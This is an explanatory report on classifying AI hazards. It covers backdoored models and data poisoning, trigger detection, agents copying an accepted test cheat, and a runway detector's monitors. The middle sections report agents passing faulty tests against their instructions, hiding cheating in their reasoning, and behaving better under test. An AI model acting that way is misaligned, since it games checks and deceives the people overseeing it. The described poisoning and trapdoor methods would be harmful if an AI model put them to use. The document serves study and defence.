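| Trojan horse | Does harm while passing for a useful program | A free model that summarises documents well and has another behaviour hidden in its weights |
| Logic bomb | Waits for a date or an event, then does damage | A detector that ignores stop signs whenever a yellow square is in view |
| Trapdoor | Lets someone past the access controls | An assistant that answers requests it should refuse if the prompt contains a secret phrase |

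A reviewer of conventional software may be able to find the malicious lines of code, but a model's hidden behaviour is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, none of which looks wrong by itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats tampered code and tampered weights as separate problems. A model file can carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it. Malware scanners are the first defence against that, but they don't detect behaviour that the model has learned.

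An outsider can put such behaviour into the weights by poisoning the training data with harmful examples, a supplier can deliver a model that already has a backdoor, and an employee can alter the training code or the finished weights. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists programmers, testers and janitors among the people with enough access to sabotage software during development.

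### From a person outside to a property inside

All of these hazards start with a person outside the model and end as a property of the model, so the label depends on when the analyst looks. With the boundary around the model, the yellow-square backdoor changes like this:

| When the analyst looks | What there is to find | Origin | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Altered pictures in a supplier's delivery | External | Refuse the delivery |
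| After training | A model that ignores signs near yellow squares | Internal | Discard the model |
| During a failure | A yellow square, and the model's response to it | External trigger, internal weakness | Withdraw the model and rely on backups |

Published schemes differ for the same reason. Yampolskiy classifies by how an AI became dangerous, so he puts sabotage and deliberately bad training data under external causes, while in the 2004 taxonomy every development fault is internal. The internal label suits a finished model, but the hazard record should still include the act that introduced the behaviour, if known, because the same person or supplier may have tampered with other models.

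Insiders are difficult to guard against because they can pass the checks that stop outsiders. A digital signature on the finished weights shows whether anyone has changed them since signing, but a model that learned a backdoor in training gets a valid signature too. The team therefore depends on its records of who supplied the data and who changed the training code. The people who train the model shouldn't be able to edit those records.

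### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from text on the web, where anyone can post, including attackers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the attacks it tested did not require control of a fixed share of the training text. Until recently, researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text.

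The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured this using perplexity, which is high when a text is unpredictable. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200.

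For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set held about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

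The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues planted a trapdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may take more examples to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

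### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. The model answers questions about capital cities and has been trained to ignore wrong suggestions from the user, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts it answers correctly, is about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which it follows the wrong suggestion, is close to 1.00.

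A larger accuracy test would only measure the 0.88 more precisely, and guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take 29 days to try at a thousand a second. Three-word phrases would take nearly 4,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but much harder if it merely agrees with a mistake.

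### Looking for the trigger

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on this problem called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to examine a finished model. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

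Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, a simple version searches for one change δ that pushes many different pictures x towards the same wrong answer t:

minimise over δ the average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

As before, L is the loss and f is the model. The number λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. An adversarial attack can change each picture differently, but a trigger is a single change that has to work on nearly all of them. The tester repeats the search for every possible answer t. If reaching each of nine classes takes changes to about 400 pixels and reaching the tenth takes only 30, the tenth is worth examining more closely.

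Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it needs much more computation. They are pessimistic about large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Microsoft has since found ways to speed up the search for triggers in language models. A model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples that planted it, and may reproduce fragments of them when the prompt consists of the special markers from its chat format. Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. Two signs of a trigger are that the model attends to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt and that its output becomes far less random. Part of a trigger can also activate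 the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. This makes the search far easier, because trying 50,000 single words at a thousand a second takes less than a minute.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

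A trigger defined by meaning is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger. Only one, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and even that question wouldn't have activated it.

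Defenders can also watch for a backdoor becoming active, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity detected activation with an AUROC above 99% in controlled tests. Most alarms could still be false, because real triggers are rare. For smaller models that classify text, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, propose an anomaly score based on the model's attention and gradients.

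A team that finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and found that the internal features that recognise the trigger don't necessarily control the switch, although disabling certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who deletes the feature that responds most clearly to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, since some of the backdoor may remain after any repair. If the system can hurt people and the team has data it trusts, training a new model is safer.

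### Triggers that nobody planted

A successful search still doesn't establish intent. The TrojAI teams found "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model has learned from its data without anyone planting them. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a patch of grass may make the model report a cow. Trigger inversion can find the grass just as it can find a planted yellow square, and an attacker can exploit either. Microsoft likewise warns that harmless mistakes in a model's development can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

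The classification depends on how the shortcut got into the data. Three hundred pictures with yellow squares and missing labels, all added from one account on one evening, suggest sabotage, while ten thousand holiday photographs of cows in fields do not. If the records are missing, the analyst should mark the intent as unknown and still fix the weakness.

### Can a system's own conduct be intentional?

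In the cases so far, a human intended the harm, but some schemes also allow for an AI that intends it. Yampolskiy divides external causes into "on purpose", "by mistake" and "environment", and puts all internal causes under "independently". This last category covers systems that modify themselves, and its examples include an AI that passes every test for years while it waits to take over.

Yampolskiy doesn't divide the internal causes by intent. Some sound intentional, but others don't, such as the swearing of IBM's Watson, which Yampolskiy attributes to learning from bad data. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scheme by classifying separately who or what caused a risk and whether it was intentional. In this version, an AI can be the cause, and a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An AI deceiving its users to reach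 a goal would count as an intentional risk caused by an AI.

This usage is practical because testers need to take the same precautions with such a system as with an attacker. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, its average test score is misleading, however many tests the team runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained agents with a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Testers can take this possibility seriously without deciding whether a model has intentions as a person does.

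The objection to the word is that it covers too much and obscures who made the mistake. Suppose a route planner minimises travel time and its developers left out speed limits. Speeding is an expected outcome of its goal, yet most engineers would say that the developers gave it the wrong goal. Training can produce the same kind of error less visibly. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can teach it to pursue a payoff displayed on its screen at the expense of the real task. This behaviour carried over to areas outside its training. Slattery and colleagues themselves write that humans may introduce such misaligned behaviour during development. In the 2004 taxonomy it would be a non-malicious development fault, and someone would be responsible for correcting it.

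The two sides are partly answering different questions. How the behaviour arose determines who should fix it, while how the system responds to testing determines what evidence to trust. Even when a model has acquired a habit by accident, testers may need to assume that it could hide the habit.

### The agents that copied a cheat

Vaid's study makes a good test case because the agents broke a rule in their instructions. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions were to not tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant passing the faulty test.

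Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents with the same weights in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures resemble those of a backdoor, because the model behaves well in ordinary tests and misbehaves almost every time a certain input appears. But there is no evidence that anyone planted this response, so it is closer to a natural Trojan, with an accepted cheat as the trigger.

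Under Slattery and colleagues' definition, the agents probably meant to cheat, since passing the test was the goal and breaking the rule was a foreseeable way to reach it. The agents also responded to approval, as a person might. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When one added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as grounds for copying. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a model's behaviour, so the label experiments are better evidence that acceptance worked as permission.

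Another explanation from Vaid, which doesn't involve permission, is that the record gave the agents a method that worked when every honest solution failed. This would account for the 68% who copied after the reversal. It also fits an experiment in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Both explanations are probably partly right. A model that has learned to produce approved work and to imitate the examples in front of it could do all of this without any aim beyond finishing the task.

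Differences between models also suggest training as a cause. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain why it never cheated. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but tested only one model from Anthropic.

Starting a new conversation seems to remove most of the record's influence. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, the model remains just as susceptible to the next accepted cheat.

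Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents in a separate incident may have been easier to influence because they were already looking for a way to cheat. They were otherwise unlikely to find their peers' messages. That explanation fits this case less well, because Vaid supplied the record as a normal part of the team's work.

In the four-class table, the accepted cheat is an external trigger if the boundary is drawn around a single agent. The agent's readiness to break a rule after seeing that cheat is an internal, unintentional weakness. If the boundary is drawn around the whole team, both are internal. The trigger is intentional only if someone put the cheat in the record to corrupt the others. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, as a tester would, but agents also cheated without a planted example. In teams that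 began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Calling the weakness unintentional keeps the developers responsible for it and doesn't justify less strict testing. Agents that behave well alone can behave badly around other agents, so Vaid recommends testing them with other agents' graded work in view. The study covers only programming problems with one faulty test, so a team whose agents do other work needs its own version, such as a shared record in which a colleague has skipped a required check and received approval. The team also has good reason to withhold the "accepted" label until code has passed tests that the agents can't see. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already labeled it "accepted".

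## A worked classification for a runway detector

A camera-based landing system calculates an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in its images, so it first has to find the runway. Dario and colleagues trained a detector to do this, added three monitors and published the results in April 2026. An analyst can use their figures to draw up a hazard table for a real detector and check which rows account for most of the errors.

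Airliners can already land automatically, but *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) explains that the current method is expensive for airports and reduces landings per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway and land. A camera system could take over some of that work, especially if airlines start flying with one pilot.

### The detector and its specified conditions

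The detector is a small version of YOLOv5, a common object-detection model. It draws a box around each runway it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Dario and colleagues took a pretrained copy and trained it further on pictures from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. Most of these pictures come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery as it would look from a chosen point in the air.

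The specification, or operational design domain, has four conditions. The runway must have the standard markings, it must be fully visible, the weather must be clear and the time must be daytime, and the aircraft must be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of limits on the aircraft's position and attitude:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
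| Angle of the approach path above the ground | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Angle to either side of the centreline | Up to 4° |
| Roll to either side | Up to 10° |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose down |
| Yaw to either side of the runway's heading | Up to 10° |

Three nautical miles out, the cone is about 780 metres wide and 155 metres high.

After removing the training pictures from outside the cone, the researchers had 6,410 pictures of 22 runways for training and 1,458 pictures of 5 other runways for validation. They kept all pictures of a runway in the same set because they are so alike that a random split would have made validation too easy. The test set has 2,212 pictures of 79 more runways, including some pictures from outside the cone.

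All these pictures are synthetic. LARD also has 103 labelled frames from videos of real landings, but the researchers left them out because the detector had been trained only on synthetic pictures. The results therefore show how well it detects runways in Google Earth images, and could be different for images from a real camera.

The specification has also changed since. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original cone produced unrealistic landings and defines a new one. An aircraft with a yaw of 15° is outside the old cone but can be inside the new one. The new version also covers airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic, but it still leaves out bad weather. A hazard table should therefore name the version of the specification it uses.

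### The hazard table

The table below is an illustration, and only its first four rows correspond to anything Dario and colleagues tested. The system boundary includes the camera, the detector and the monitors, but not the satellite receiver. Origin and intention describe the cause that determines the hazard's class. That cause is the trigger if the trigger is hostile or unfamiliar, and otherwise it is the weakness.

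| Trigger | Origin | Intention | Internal weakness | Test | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach outside the cone | External | Unintentional | No training pictures from there | Move one quantity at a time past its limit | Design domain |
| Fog | External | Unintentional | No fog in the training pictures | Fog that thickens with distance | Design domain, with a visibility reading; OOD as backup |
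| Noise from the camera's sensor | Internal | Unintentional | No noisy training pictures | Noise measured on worn cameras | OOD, with a camera self-test |
| Ordinary picture | Internal | Unintentional | Unknown flaw in what the model learned | New runways; tiny changes to the picture | Model behaviour |
| False satellite position | External | Intentional if aimed at the aircraft | Design-domain monitor trusts one position source | False positions in a simulator | Comparison with a source that doesn't use satellites |
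| Doctored runway marking | External | Intentional | Detector relies too much on a few markings | Search for patterns that work from the air | Model behaviour, still untested; runway inspections |
| Runway that sets off behaviour learned from poisoned pictures | Internal | Intentional | The learned behaviour | Audit of pictures and labels; search for triggers | None of the three reliably |

The specification requires clear weather, so strictly the design-domain monitor should reject foggy pictures. The dataset has no weather records, so the experiment assigns fog to the OOD monitor. An aircraft could get a visibility reading from the airport and apply the clear-weather rule as written.

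The intention behind satellite interference can also be unclear. On 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing people on board. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes it as a medical flight that lost GPS because of a military jamming exercise. But FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, notes that the preliminary accident report confirms the jamming without establishing how far it contributed to the crash. The jamming was deliberate, but nobody has suggested that the military was targeting this aircraft, so it belongs in the unintentional column. A false signal meant for a drone that also misleads an airliner belongs there too, although the airliner needs the same defences as it would against an attack.

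### Three monitors in series

The monitors work one after another, and a picture has to pass all three:

1. The design-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone. In the experiment, it used the exact values stored with each picture. In flight, it would use something like a GPS receiver and motion sensors.
2. The OOD monitor checks the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the ranges in the training pictures.
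3. The model-behaviour monitor checks the numbers inside the detector after it has processed the picture.

To build the third monitor, Dario and colleagues ran the detector on the training pictures and recorded the numbers from its last layer for every correct detection. They sorted these records into groups and set a range for each number in each group. The monitor rejects a picture if the last-layer numbers for a new detection don't fit any group's ranges. The method doesn't require retraining the detector, and it runs quickly.

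This monitor examines detections, so it can't check pictures in which the detector finds no runway. The aircraft needs another rule for those pictures, such as an alarm whenever the aircraft is inside the cone and the detector reports nothing.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a model that estimates the positions of points on the runway and the uncertainty of each estimate. A monitor checks these estimates using a method adapted from satellite receivers, which rejects measurements that disagree with one another by more than their uncertainty allows. The monitor could catch one misplaced runway corner, but it would probably miss the error if the model found all the corners of the wrong runway, because those positions would be consistent with one another.

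### What the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues count a picture as misread if the detector misses the runway or draws a box whose intersection over union with the true box is below 70%. This is stricter than the usual threshold of 50%. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores 67% and fails. Some of the misread pictures may therefore have boxes that are only slightly off, although a landing system may need the stricter threshold.

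By this standard, the detector misreads 20.2% of the test pictures, or about 447 of 2,212. The paper also reports that the detector finds 78.1% of the runways. Each picture has one runway, so that rate would mean at least 484 misread pictures, not 447. The researchers may have used different confidence thresholds for the two figures. The monitor results are based on the 20.2% figure.

Safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct answers rejected) are also shares of all pictures. Two sums make the results easier to check:

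safety gain + residual hazard = share of pictures misread

safety gain + availability cost = share of pictures rejected

The second sum, given in the last column of this table, is the number of errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random. The other counts come from rounded shares, so each may be off by about one.

| Monitor | Misread pictures caught | Misread pictures missed | Good pictures rejected | Misread pictures caught at random |
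|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 102 | 345 | 352 | 92 |
| OOD | 91 | 356 | 332 | 85 |
| Model behaviour | 88 | 358 | 146 | 47 |
| All three | 215 | 232 | 688 | 182 |

Together, the monitors reject 903 pictures, catching 215 errors, almost half of the total, but also rejecting 688 good pictures. Rejecting 903 pictures at random would have caught about 182 errors. Of the 1,309 pictures that pass all three monitors, 17.7% are still misread, compared with 20.2% without monitors.

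Only the model-behaviour monitor does much better than chance on this test. The other two beat chance by margins small enough to be luck. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the pictures even though nobody had altered them. With 1% cut-offs, it should reject only about 4% of familiar pictures, so the new airports may look different from the 22 training runways.

The design-domain monitor still has a use despite its result, because it enforces the specification, and a simple rule about position is much easier to certify than a neural network. But the detector's error rate is about 22% outside the cone and 20% inside, so the detector doesn't stop working at the cone's edge. Bougacha and colleagues tested another detector on runways seen from just outside the new cone. It found 4,632 of 8,178 when trained only on runways inside the limits, and 7,808 when the training also included runways just outside.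 A team worried about slightly crooked approaches can therefore widen the training data as well as reject pictures.

Most of the errors belong in the fourth row of the hazard table. The first two monitors together miss 281 of the 447 misread pictures, so 63% of the errors occur inside the cone on pictures with ordinary brightness, colour and edges. The third monitor catches 49 of these 281 but rejects another 80 good pictures. Better weather sensors or a stricter cone would do little about the remaining 232. The team needs a better detector, or a second source of position that tends to fail on different pictures.

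Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their combined gain of 215 errors is close to the sum of their separate gains, 281. But if each of the three monitors caught as many errors as it does now, independently of the others, together they would catch about 226, so the small overlap isn't evidence that each monitor finds a different kind of error. The researchers accept that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in a safety-critical system.

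Counting pictures one at a time also doesn't show when the rejections happen. Rejecting a picture three miles out may do no harm, because another follows a moment later, but a run of rejections close to the ground may force the crew to abandon the landing. In the general definition from Guerin and colleagues, safety gain compares what happens afterwards with and without the monitor, so it can be negative if the rejections create danger. Measuring that would require simulating whole approaches.

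### Fog, noise and a monitor that rejects everything

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test pictures with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. They left the recorded positions alone, so the design-domain monitor couldn't notice any difference. Some of the results for the OOD monitor, as shares of all pictures, are:

| Change to the pictures | Misread by the detector | Rejected by the OOD monitor | Misread and accepted |
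|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| Thickest fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Weakest noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

Under the strongest noise, the monitor rejects every picture. It therefore catches all of the roughly 1,805 errors, which the paper counts as a success, but it also rejects about 407 pictures that the detector read correctly. Under the weakest noise, the detector is still right on 68% of pictures, and the monitor rejects nearly all of those too.

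The researchers consider such high rejection rates acceptable because damaged pictures are rare. That is reasonable for the strongest noise, which makes the detector useless anyway, but less convincing for fog. Even in the thickest fog, the detector is still correct on 71% of the pictures, and real fog can last for the whole approach. The aircraft would lose its camera system when visibility was poor, and the crew would need another way to land.

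Frosted blur causes the opposite problem. At medium strength, it nearly doubles the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejects about as many pictures as it does when nothing is wrong. The monitor misses about 723 of 854 errors, though it would have seemed perfect to a team that tested only with noise. This blur presumably changes the four properties too little.

The model-behaviour monitor does worse than chance in noise. Under the strongest noise, it rejects 13% of the pictures, and the detector misreads only 36% of those, compared with 82% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor. Another possible reason is that the detector often finds no runway in heavy noise, which leaves the monitor nothing to check.

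Fog and sensor noise have different origins, and the hazard table puts them in different rows. The OOD monitor gives the same alarm for both because both produce images with unusual statistics. Ferreira and colleagues also group sensor failures with changes in weather, as two sources of covariate shift. Grouping them works for detection but not for repair, since fog clears by itself and a worn sensor will be just as noisy on the next flight. A second camera can help tell them apart, because fog should affect both cameras and a worn sensor only one.

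A more informative monitor would report the conditions along with the alarm. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) built one for cars in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. It learns readable rules that link errors to conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. On their driving data, it improved safety more than the monitors they compared it with, while keeping the system available. A runway version would need weather records, which LARD lacks.

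### When the position signal is false

The design-domain monitor is only as reliable as the position it receives. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, reports that satellite jamming and spoofing have become more intense and more sophisticated. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but spoofing can take longer to detect. The false position can persist after the aircraft has left the affected area, including during the approach.

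A false position can cause the monitor to make two kinds of error. Two nautical miles out, the cone extends about 260 metres to each side of the centreline. If the aircraft is 300 metres off to one side and a false signal puts it on the centreline, the monitor accepts pictures it should reject. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the signal puts it 300 metres off, the monitor rejects every picture. The second case may be worse, because the camera doesn't depend on satellites and the rejected pictures might have exposed the false position. A safer design would calculate a position from the picture first, compare it with the satellite position, and warn the crew if the two disagree.

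Any other source in the comparison has to be independent too. Aircraft often combine satellite and motion-sensor positions, and EASA lists errors in these combined positions among the symptoms of spoofing. The agency's bulletin recommends checking the position against navigation aids that don't use satellites, and comparing satellite time with another clock.

Pilots may not notice quickly enough to make up for a weak monitor. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave 30 student pilots false navigation data in three simulated flights. In one, an approach in poor visibility, a false heading led towards the parallel runway. Across the three flights, the pilots took an average of 47 seconds to respond. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second covers 3.3 kilometres in that time, more than half the length of the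 cone. The experiment left out the alarms and air traffic controllers that would help professional crews, but the researchers also couldn't falsify the map display, which made the task easier.

### Doctored markings and poisoned pictures

Dario and colleagues expect the model-behaviour monitor to help against adversarial attacks, but they didn't test any. Such a test is feasible on the same dataset, LARD. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) altered LARD pictures with seven attack methods. For a model they had trained to resist attacks, the average error in quantities such as distance and pitch rose only from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic pictures, and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real ones. But they used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would resist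 a new method.

These attacks also change the picture file, whereas a doctored marking has to work when seen from the air. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reviews research in which printed patterns hid objects from detectors or changed what the detectors reported. One of the studies found that the effect depended strongly on the camera. None of this research involved runways, where a pattern would have to be large to show up from a distance. The pictures in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, so one pixel spans about 6 metres at three nautical miles and 1.1 metres at one kilometre. A pattern a metre wide would be too small to register until the last kilometre. An attacker would need access to the runway and either a very large pattern or one that works late in the approach.

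Poisoning the training data might take less effort. LARD's software labels its synthetic pictures automatically from the coordinates of each runway's corners. The training set has about 451 pictures per runway, so changing one runway's coordinates would mislabel all of that runway's pictures without altering the pictures themselves. Honest mistakes in the coordinates look much the same. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was often wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings. They corrected the coordinates using overhead pictures of each runway end. The same check could expose tampering, but a wrong coordinate alone wouldn't show whether someone had changed it on purpose.

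Poisoned data would also affect the monitors. The OOD monitor takes its ranges from the training pictures, so a poisoned picture helps define what counts as familiar. The model-behaviour monitor learns from detections that match the labels, so if the labels are false, it learns to accept the behaviour the attacker wanted. The team should therefore build and test both monitors with pictures and coordinates from a different source.

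## Checking the classification against other schemes

A second analyst studying the same runway detector might label some hazards differently or add rows to the table. A finished classification should therefore pass three tests: two people place the same hazard in the same class, no hazard is missing, and a different label would change what the team does. Other published schemes help with each test, partly because they differ from the four-class table.

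### Would two analysts choose the same label?

To find out, a team can ask two people to label the same hazards separately. The share of matching labels can mislead, because most hazards in a typical list are unintentional and two careless analysts would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

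Suppose two analysts sort 100 hazards. Each calls 10 of them intentional, but they have only 5 of those in common. They also agree that 85 are unintentional, so their observed agreement is 90%. Random labels in the same proportions would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Of the 15 hazards that at least one analyst called intentional, they agreed on a third.

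Published figures on agreement between reviewers come from small tests. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified 10 AI incidents under five schemes. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. On the usual scale, these values count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement.

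One of the five schemes covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. On these questions, all eight language models in the study matched the reviewers' final labels more often than the reviewers had matched each other. This comparison favours the models, because the reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. If they had agreed on 21 of 30 labels and adopted one reviewer's answer for each of the other 9, they would have matched each other 70% of the time, but the final labels 85% of the time on average. A model that matched 80% of the final labels would then exceed the reviewers' agreement with each other but still match the final labels less often than the average reviewer.

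A team that uses a model as its second analyst should also run it several times. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own labels 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents in an earlier version of the tracker had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's.

There is less evidence for the AI Risk Repository, where the tracker gets its questions about cause. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk and haven't tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels. In a trial of choosing which articles to read, two of them agreed on 21 of 23, but the trial didn't involve classifying risks.

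None of these studies measured agreement on whether a cause is internal or external, so a team has to measure it itself. It can have analysts classify the hazards twice, first with only the name of each hazard, then with the system boundary and the cause written down. If kappa rises sharply, the analysts had different boundaries or causes in mind the first time. If it stays low, the definitions need revising.

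### What other schemes add

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses nearly the same two distinctions as the four-class table. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. The paper is for people who protect critical infrastructure, where engineers from different fields use "safety" and "security" in different senses.

The four-class table shows where a cause arose but not what is harmed. Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security, which is based on the direction of the harm, adds this information. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) draws the same distinction and proposes separate Chinese terms for the two. It also warns that safety features, such as an emergency maintenance password, can give attackers a way in. An analyst can allow for this by adding a row to the hazard table for each safeguard that someone could use against the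 system.

Siva Kumar and colleagues sort machine-learning failures only by intention, into 11 intentional and 6 unintended kinds. For each kind of attack, they note whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker breaks ordinary access rules. In 7 of the 11, the attacker breaks no such rules, so a security team that looks only for break-ins would miss these attacks.

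The AI Risk Repository is much larger. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page still gives the older figure of "more than 1,600". Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of the risks, or 86%, by cause. Of the rest, 136 contained too little information and 87 didn't fit their definition of a risk. Others had descriptions too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". The shares are:

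| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What caused the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Was it intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These shares reflect what people have written about, not how often each kind of harm happens, but they help identify neglected subjects. For example, only about 2% of the coded risks, or roughly 30, are classified as intentional, caused by humans and occurring before deployment, the category that includes planted backdoors.

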